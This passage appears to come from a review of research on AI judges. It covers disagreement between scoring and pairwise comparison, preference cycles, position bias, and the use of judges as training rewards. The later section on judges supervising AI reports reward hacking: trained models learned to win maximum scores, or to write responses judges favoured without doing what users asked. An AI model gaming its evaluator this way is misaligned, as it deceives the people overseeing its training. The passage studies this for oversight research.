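Most of the disagreement comes from pairs that tied in one format but not the other. GPT-3.5 picked opposite winners on only 8.9% of all pairs, but this understates the problem because the model named a winner in both formats on only 23.2% of pairs. On those pairs, the winners were opposite 38% of the time, compared with 34% for people and 50% for coin flips. GPT-3.5's overall agreement of 42% is also barely better than chance. Given how often each format produced ties and wins, unrelated verdicts would have agreed on about 38% of pairs.

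The human figure partly reflects disagreement between people, because one group gave the ratings and another made the comparisons. This disagreement can't explain GPT-3.5's result. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

Bansal and colleagues found that the inconsistent pairs were closer in perceived quality. When people rated one answer higher than the other, their ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the comparison picked the same answer and 1.28 if it picked the other one. For GPT-3.5, the gaps were nearly the same, at 1.22 and 1.12.

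Tests of newer judges provide stronger evidence on closeness. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons on 77.7% of the easy pairs but only 41.5% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement fell from 68.5% to 32.5%. Rates below 50% suggest many ties, because without ties even random scores would match the comparisons half the time.

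The same judge can therefore look mostly consistent or mostly inconsistent, depending on which pairs it compares. The answers Bansal and colleagues used also came from a single model, so their 58% is probably due largely to how similar those answers were.

### Seeing the answers together

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown together, and these still disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Both methods ask for a rating, so the disagreement can't come from the difference between rating and choosing. Seeing the answers together is a more likely cause, although some of the disagreement may be noise or ties.

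One of their examples shows how this could happen. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and had "PersonX" as its answer. Neither response contained a blank. The first was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the second was a longer story that broke more of the rules. People who rated the responses separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. But two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, and one called the short response "kind of boring in comparison".

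This fits Tripathi and colleagues' view that comparison draws attention away from the instructions and towards style. However, Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their abstract, where people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. These few examples can't show which pattern is more common.

### Systems that look better in one format

The disagreement also affected which system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

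When people compared answers directly, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, those chosen by the ratings model 39.2%, and those chosen by the comparison model 45.1%. The gains over random choice were 5.3 percentage points for the ratings model and 11.2 for the comparison model. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. The advantage of training on comparisons therefore disappeared under ratings, but it did not clearly reverse, because a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance with 553 instructions.

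In a test with smaller reward models and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the ranking of the two reward models reversed when the evaluation format changed. Answers chosen by the model trained on comparisons won 47.3% of the time under comparison and 42.0% under rating. Answers chosen by the model trained on ratings won 43.9% and 47.7%, respectively. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and trained both reward models with the same method, so the training method doesn't explain it.

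The human results are more surprising, because the reward models had learned only from GPT-3.5. When it compared answers, GPT-3.5 must have favoured something that people also favour when they compare answers but not when they rate them. If the comparison model's larger training set had made it better in general, its answers should have done better under ratings too. A developer who trains a system on comparisons and tests it with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement, even if the test uses human evaluators.

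### Removing ties with TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* proposes a method for reducing contradictions in both formats. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the scores of two answers, and let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge prefers $x$ in a comparison, −1 if it prefers $y$, and 0 if it declares a tie. The scores and the comparison are inconsistent if

$$\operatorname{sign}(S_x - S_y) \neq C(x,y)$$

As in Bansal and colleagues' count, a tie in only one format is an inconsistency, just as opposite winners are.

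The paper also counts contradictions among comparisons. A judge that prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ should prefer $x$ to $z$. The paper counts a violation if the judge instead prefers $z$ to $x$, which forms a cycle, or declares a tie between them. It also counts a violation if $x$ ties with $y$ and $y$ ties with $z$, but $x$ does not tie with $z$.

Most of these violations are broken chains of ties, which can be reasonable. Suppose a judge can't detect differences in quality of less than half a point, and three answers have qualities of 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but correctly prefer the third to the first. Position bias creates more ties when each pair is judged in both orders and conflicting verdicts are recorded as ties.

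The remedy works as follows:

1. For scoring, the judge uses a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one.
2. The method adjusts the probabilities of the possible scores so that they add up to 1, computes the expected score, and converts it back to the original range.
3. For comparisons, the judge sees each pair in both orders and gives probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie.
4. The method adds the two probabilities for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total.

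In symbols, the total for outcome $k$ is

$$m[k] = p_1[k] + p_2[-k]$$

The minus sign is there because swapping the order turns a win for the answer shown first into a win for the answer shown second. An alternative keeps the verdict from whichever order is more predictable to the judge, but it removed fewer violations for three of the four judges tested.

The next table shows the results before and after, in per cent.

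| Judge | Pairs where scores and comparison disagree | Sets of five answers with a violation | Comparisons that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 54.7 → 17.8 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 37.0 → 8.5 | 75.7 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 24.3 → 6.0 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

The rates for sets of five look high partly because each set contains ten groups of three, and a violation in any group counts against the whole set. If each group independently had a 2% chance of a violation, about 18% of the sets would contain at least one. In sets of four answers, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 7.2% to 1.9%.

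Part of the improvement is automatic because the method produces fewer ties, which leaves fewer chains of ties that can be violated. Choosing the longer answer every time would also remove almost all the violations. The accuracy in the last column is better evidence, but a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking ties at random would also raise accuracy somewhat.

The first column shows how much rounding matters. Expected scores hardly ever tie, yet about four-fifths of GPT-4o's contradictions and nearly two-thirds of Llama-3.1-70B's remained. Some of these must be ties in the comparisons, which conflict with any difference in expected scores, however small. In the rest, the scores and the comparisons pick opposite winners, which rounding can't explain.

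The two formats may also disagree because they combine criteria differently, as in the example of accuracy, detail and tone. If this were the main cause, asking about one criterion at a time should reduce the disagreement. But when Llama-3.1-70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, its scores and comparisons disagreed on an average of 52.2% of pairs before the remedy and 41.5% after it. The questions and answers differed from those in the main test, so the separate criteria may not have caused the increase over that test. Still, the result provides no evidence that separating criteria makes a judge more consistent.

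Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily help either. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output contradicted itself on 58.8% of pairs, twice as often as the ordinary version. The paper suggests that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b generally became more consistent when it reasoned for longer, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause.

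### Preferences that form a cycle

A judge that compares answers in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores can't form such a cycle, because any set of numbers can be put in order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on the instructions from AlpacaEval, using a judge to compare answers within four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate in the group whose models were closest in ability.

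GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle 21% to 23% of the time in every group. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of winners across three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore barely more consistent than coin flips. The researchers suspect that it couldn't tell which answers were better and mostly followed its biases.

Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B. They also had these judges rank three answers at once, then replaced one answer. This reversed the judge's preference between the other two in 10.5% and 7.1% of cases, respectively. The rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when the replaced answer came first in the prompt. Some of these reversals may be noise, but they suggest that a preference between two answers can depend on what else the judge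 sees.

Cycles on individual instructions mostly cancel out in a leaderboard. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the ranking still changed with the choice of baseline model. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.95 to 0.964. This takes far more comparisons, so they also designed a tournament that matches a new model with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, it needs about five opponents instead of 19.

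Feng and colleagues measured order effects and incoherent rankings together. Six answers form 15 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. One measure is the share of pairs whose two verdicts conflict. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs, easy | Order-dependent pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
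|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

For the models, the second measure adds little to the first. Every order-dependent pair contains at least one verdict that has to change. On the hard questions, GPT-5-Chat averaged 6.5 such pairs, which leaves only about 0.2 of its 6.7 changes for cycles and other contradictions between pairs. Order effects are clearly the larger problem, although there may be more cycles than this suggests, because an order-dependent pair can be counted either way and so can hide a cycle.

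The 33.2% for people isn't directly comparable with a model's figure. Different people judged the two orders, so the human figure includes disagreement between individuals, while a model's figure comes from a single judge.

Feng and colleagues think judges change their criteria from pair to pair. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Order dependence fell by a relative 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make them all consistent fell by a relative 11.0%. If a fixed rubric keeps the criteria constant, then shifts in criteria explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

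### Asking the same question 50 times

Random noise can also make the two formats disagree. Yagubyan measured an average repeat disagreement of 13.6% over 50 runs, but the rate varied widely across the 29 tasks. GPT-4o-mini's verdict never changed on eight tasks, while on another eight it differed from the model's majority verdict more than 20% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's rate reached 56% on one reasoning task, which is possible only because a tie was a third option.

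This unevenness makes repetition less effective. If every task had a repeat disagreement of 13.6%, a majority vote over three runs would match the stable verdict about 95% of the time. In the experiment, reaching that level took 11 runs on average. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A repeatable verdict can still depend on arbitrary choices. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks.

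Yagubyan calls it a paradox that the judges named winners although their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points. But repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so with 50 scores per answer, the difference between two averages has a standard error of only about 0.12. Both gaps are larger than noise alone would usually produce, so the judges probably did rate at least some of the answers slightly differently.

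In the comparisons Landesberg tested, the judges often picked the slightly better of two answers with tied scores, which doesn't contradict the scores. A better test of the paradox would be how often the judges preferred the answer with the lower average score.

The study is also small, and its pairs were deliberately close, so judges should be more stable on ordinary material. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as position bias. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote (GPT-4o wrote the other), and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could partly explain the result.

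### Consistent but biased

If the correct verdicts form a coherent ranking, a judge that contradicts itself must have at least one verdict wrong. We can therefore estimate a minimum error rate without knowing the right answers. On hard questions, GPT-5-Chat would have to change an average of 6.7 of its 30 verdicts per question to be consistent, so at least 22% of them were wrong.

Consistency does not establish that a judge is right. A judge that always chooses the longer answer gives the same verdict every time, whatever order the answers appear in, and its preferences never form a cycle. If it also scores answers by length, its scores and comparisons agree perfectly. It passes every test of consistency even if the longer answers are worse.

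More consistent judges do tend to be more accurate, though. Across the 13 judges Feng and colleagues tested, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rank correlation between order dependence and error rate was 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Stronger models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that making a particular judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

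Consistency figures are also hard to compare between tests because they depend heavily on how close the answers are. Brocai and Becker argue that agreement with people on individual pairs has the same weakness.

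## What the choice means when AI judges supervise AI

A judge supervises another model when its verdict determines what that model learns, which of its answers a user sees, or whether an answer reaches the user at all. These jobs need different kinds of verdict. A training reward must rank the answers to one prompt, selection must pick the best one, and a pass-or-fail check must determine whether an answer is good enough.

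### Order, winner and level

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is that it is safe at any dose, and the other is that it is safe at the normal dose. Both are dangerous, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. A judge comparing the two correctly picks the second, but its verdict doesn't show that this answer is also unsafe to send. A tie wouldn't show this either, since two good answers can also tie. A "both bad" option would, but only because the judge would then have to assess how good the answers are as well as compare them. If the judge instead scores each answer 2 out of 7 and the pass mark is 5, the system rejects both.

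Training needs the order and can do without the level. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, give the formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it:

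$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four answers get rewards of 6, 6, 6 and 9, the last has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four get a 6, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if one answer was clearly better. Adding two points to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is equally overgenerous to all the answers does no harm here.

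Expected scores break most ties, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used them as rewards to get a finer signal. But dividing rewards by their standard deviation magnifies tiny gaps. Rewards of 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 produce exactly the same advantages as 6, 6, 6 and 9. Gaps that small can be noise, so the model may be learning from chance when its answers are about equally good.

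Selecting an answer requires knowing only which candidate is best, but a tie for first place leaves the choice unsettled. Pairwise comparison has a mixed record at finding the best of several answers. Selection also produces a winner when every candidate is bad, so it needs a pass-or-fail check.

### How a bias becomes a habit

Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers to a prompt, four in a plain tone and four in an assertive one. The judge compares every pair, always prefers an assertive answer to a plain one, and otherwise declares a tie. Each assertive answer beats four rivals and ties with three, which is a win rate of 79% counting a tie as half a win, while each plain answer has a win rate of 21%. The assertive answers get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones get −1. Training therefore makes the model write assertively more often, and this can continue until it hardly ever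 writes plainly.

A pointwise judge whose expected scores are 0.1 higher for assertive answers would also produce advantages of +1 and −1. If the judge instead scored in whole numbers and gave every answer a 6, the advantages would be zero. Coarse scores hide small differences in quality, but in this case they would also keep the judge's bias out of training. Real answers usually differ in quality as well as tone, so what the model learns depends on how much each affects the judge's scores.

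Tripathi and colleagues measured how often judges prefer an answer after an assertive rewrite, and the advantage is calculated arithmetically from the judge's verdict. There is also direct evidence that training can amplify a judge's other preferences. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator trained to maximise a reward model's scores drifted towards a dark style. But none of these studies trained one model on scores and another on comparisons and then measured how assertive each became. The claim that comparisons would produce the more assertive model is an inference from the reversal rates.

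### The same training data in both formats

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges in both formats on the same 22,000 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary user prompts, a language model wrote the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the prompt.

Both kinds of judge reasoned in writing. The pairwise judge then picked the better answer and got a reward of 1 if it was right. The pointwise judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate call, and got a reward of 1 if the better answer had the higher score. It therefore learned to score from pairwise labels, without anyone having to define what each score meant.

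The table gives percentage results for Llama-based judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. PPE Correctness contains pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs written by GPT-4o.

| Test and judge size | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pairwise, verdict changed with order | Pointwise, right | Pointwise, tied | Pairwise, half credit | Pointwise, half credit |
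|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 39.1 | 36.8 | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 42.0 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0 | 20.6 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judges do better on the strict measure, which counts a pairwise judge as right only if it picks the better answer in both orders. The last two columns remove this handicap by averaging the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and giving the pointwise judge half credit for each tie, the expected score if ties were broken at random. The formats are then less than a point apart on PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench, each format leads once, by margins that could be due to chance with 350 pairs.

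The two formats fail differently. On PPE Correctness, the larger pairwise judge picked the wrong answer in both orders on about 17% of pairs, while the pointwise judge scored the wrong answer higher on about 21%. The pairwise judge left more pairs undecided, because its choice changed with the answer order more often than the pointwise judge gave both answers the same score.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a small pairwise judge, rewarding it only when it was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, it contradicted itself on 28.7% of pairs, down from 36.8%, but its average accuracy over the two orders did not improve, going from 58.8% to 58.3%.

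### Training on scores and training on comparisons

A judge's accuracy is only indirect evidence about the model it trains. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how the judging format affects training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt and three to five criteria written for it. On each criterion, the judge compared every pair of answers in one version and scored each answer in the other. Both versions used the same model, judge, number of training steps and method of computing the reward. The reward measured how close each answer came to the best results in its group across the criteria.

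The model trained on comparisons averaged 63.02 out of 100 on four benchmarks, and the one trained on scores averaged 57.86. Most of that lead remained when two answers were compared on all the criteria in one call instead of a separate call for each criterion, which gave an average of 62.23.

The lead was 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, which both compare a model's answers with a baseline's, but only 1.4 and 1.9 on the other two benchmarks. Evaluation can favour models trained in its own format, so some of the lead may come from the format of the tests. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded all four benchmarks, so a model that had learned to match that judge's preferences would score well even if other readers saw no improvement.

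*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for the final evaluation. During training, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers to 1,000 user prompts. It scored each answer either alone or alongside others in the same prompt, and its reward was the average of those scores. The results are win rates in per cent.

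| Scores used as the reward | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Each answer alone | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each answer beside one randomly chosen answer | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

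Scoring answers in pairs beat scoring them alone on every test, although the error margins overlap for creative writing. But the all-pairs version averaged 14 scores for each answer, while scoring alone used only one. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test averaging 14 separate scores for each answer, which would have been a fairer comparison. The advantage was much smaller when each answer was paired with only one other, chosen at random, which brought the amount of judging closer to that of scoring alone.

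Judges that score outputs one at a time may still provide some of the benefit of comparison if their scores are compared afterwards. *Pref-GRPO* includes a version that kept the same reward model and scores but turned the scores into win rates within each group of images. This substantially reduced the drift towards dark images. The reason may be that a win rate ignores the margin, so exaggerating a style earns no extra reward once an image already outscores the others in its group.

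Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a related result about training a reward model on existing scores. They write the true reward for answer $a$ to prompt $x$ as $f(x,a) + b(x)$, where $b$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. It might reflect a rater's generosity towards easy questions. Subtracting the rewards of two answers removes it:

$$r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2) = f(x,a_1) - f(x,a_2)$$

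A reward model trained on these differences never has to learn $b$. If the model comes from a finite set of possible models, the error bound for training on raw scores includes a term that more data can't remove, and the bound for training on differences omits it. For linear models, either method can work better. Training on differences removes the bias from $b$ but can give noisier estimates, so raw scores may work better when that bias is small.

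Using comparisons rather than scores as rewards takes more computation. A group of eight answers needs 8 scores, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, uses scores as rewards partly for this reason. It also reports that Qwen3.5-9B's comparisons were inconsistent between the two orders on 54.7% of pairs, so the same image could be both rewarded and penalised. Like J1, it trains its pointwise judge on pairwise preferences.

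Jia and colleagues make fewer comparisons by judging each answer against one reference answer from the group, so a group of eight needs seven. The rewards then depend on which answer serves as the reference. If it is the worst in the group, all the others beat it, and a simple win-or-lose scheme gives them the same reward.

### Learning to please the judge

A judge can agree closely with a better judge and still give scores that work poorly for training other models. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained other models on the small judges' scores and used the reference judge to evaluate the results.

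When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, training led in every case to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Most models reached the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while the reference judge's scores for the same models eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the problem. An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted it, because a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the reference judge, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter judge that did.

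With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way, they found that it had learned to write responses that judges rated highly even though they didn't do what the user asked. GPT-4.1, which compares answers on Arena-Hard, also favored these responses. The small model scored 89.6% there on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. It had learned from a pointwise judge, so changing both the judge and the format didn't expose the problem.

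Training on a pairwise judge's verdicts had the same outcome, and the resulting model reached 90.8% on creative writing. On hard prompts it reached 86.2%, compared with 39.1% for the model trained on scores. The pairwise judge was also twice the size of the pointwise one, so these results don't show that comparisons are easier to exploit. Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that deliberate manipulation worked better against scoring than against comparison.

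Aggarwal and colleagues also found that a judge's test accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. A reward model that led the public RewardBench 2 ranking raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on five mathematics competitions only from 35.2% to 36.0%. An ordinary Qwen3-32B, prompted to reason and score each answer, raised it to 41.9%. Someone choosing a judge for training should therefore try it in a short training run and have people read what the trained model writes.

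### Grading against a rubric

A pass-or-fail check depends on accurate absolute scores, so it needs a judge that can apply a fixed standard. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how capable such a judge has to be. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. A stronger model had already extracted a rubric from the official documents, with the official answer where one existed.

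The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's exam score from 79% to 93%, but it changed the average score either model gave as a judge by less than one percentage point. More expensive judges, including Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores.

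Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the detailed criteria. When the official answer was also removed, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7 percentage points. Grading remained reliable on questions the judges could solve themselves, such as a mathematics problem. Apparently, having the official answer means the judge doesn't need to work out what a correct answer looks like.

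This is less helpful for open-ended writing, which is what people most want judges for. The essay questions had no official answers, and the six models' essays got nearly identical marks whether or not the judge had a rubric. No human examiner marked any of the answers, so the essays may have been equally good. The results also show only that the judges agreed with one another, gave blank answers zero and gave official answers nearly full marks. The judges could still all have been too lenient towards partly correct work.

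*RealMath-Eval* found that problem in mathematics. Four AI judges marked 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems, using a reference solution and a rubric for each step. None matched the human expert's mark on more than 38% of the answers. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by two points or more on 26.3% of the answers, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 48.7%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points or more.

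Many of the mistakes would let bad work through. Among 64 large errors by Gemini 3 Pro, the most common kind was a disagreement about how serious a mistake was, and the judge often gave partial credit that the rubric didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Simple remedies failed. Telling the judge to verify the work before scoring raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Rewriting 72 badly misgraded answers in a standard style left the scores for 89% of them off by two points or more.

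The judges did better when the solutions to the same problems were written by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors on these solutions was 12.8%, and GPT-5.2's was 26.9%, down from 41.1% on the students' work. *RealMath-Eval* attributes the difference to human mistakes being more varied and harder for a model to predict. The lower figures are more relevant to supervising AI, but they are still high for a check that has to stop bad answers. They may also understate the error rate on a strong model's work, because its mistakes could be subtler than those of a model imitating a student.

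### A procedure that uses both formats

A supervisor can use scores to set a minimum standard and comparisons to choose among the answers that meet it:

1. Write a rubric for the prompt, with a reference answer if possible. Have a program check rules such as length, and have the judge score each answer alone on the rest. Reject every answer below the pass mark, and if none passes, report that instead of choosing the least bad one.
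2. Compare the remaining answers in pairs, in both orders, with a judge from a different model family from the one that wrote them, since judges tend to favour their own answers.
3. If the same answer wins in both orders, accept the verdict. If the verdicts contradict each other, send the pair to a person.

Suppose the earlier question about boiling water has two more answers besides A (plain) and B (assertive). Answer C wrongly attributes the lower boiling point to cold mountain air, and answer D is correct but three sentences long. The judge rejects C for its explanation, a word-processing script rejects D for its length, and A and B pass. If the judge then prefers whichever of the two comes first, its verdicts contradict each other when the order is swapped, and a person can decide that A and B are equally good.

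If the judge prefers B both times because of its confident tone, the procedure accepts the biased verdict. People would therefore need to review a random sample of the consistent verdicts too and look for features that the winners share.

The evidence for the scoring step is good when a reference answer exists and the answers are short, as in most of Lin's questions. It is poor for long mathematical reasoning, where *RealMath-Eval* found frequent large errors even with a reference solution. Program checks are more dependable, and Jia and colleagues similarly combine them with comparisons. The judge identifies how two answers differ, writes weighted criteria for those differences, and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 to 2. A program then computes the weighted average. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the verdicts are 1, 0 and −2, the average is (3 + 0 − 2)/6, or 0.17, a narrow win for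 the first answer. Jia and colleagues report steady gains from training with this system instead of a conventional reward model.

J1's results support sending pairs with contradictory verdicts to people. On PPE Correctness, the larger pairwise judge gave contradictory verdicts on 21.9% of pairs. It was right on 78% of the remaining pairs, compared with 73% when it judged every pair in a single order. If people judged all the contradictory pairs correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 83%, but this is a best case because many of these pairs involve difficult science or mathematics that people also get wrong.

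People can't settle every contradiction in a training run. Shen and colleagues went through their 2,560 prompts three times, with 28 pairs of answers per prompt each time, or about 215,000 pairs in total. If a judge contradicted itself on 21.9% of them, people would have to settle about 47,000. During training it is more practical to count a contradiction as half a win for each answer and have people check a sample. The full procedure is better suited to choosing answers that matter individually, or to labelling a small set of training data. The evidence for it comes from separate experiments on its parts, so anyone adopting it should first test the whole sequence on answers that people have already judged.
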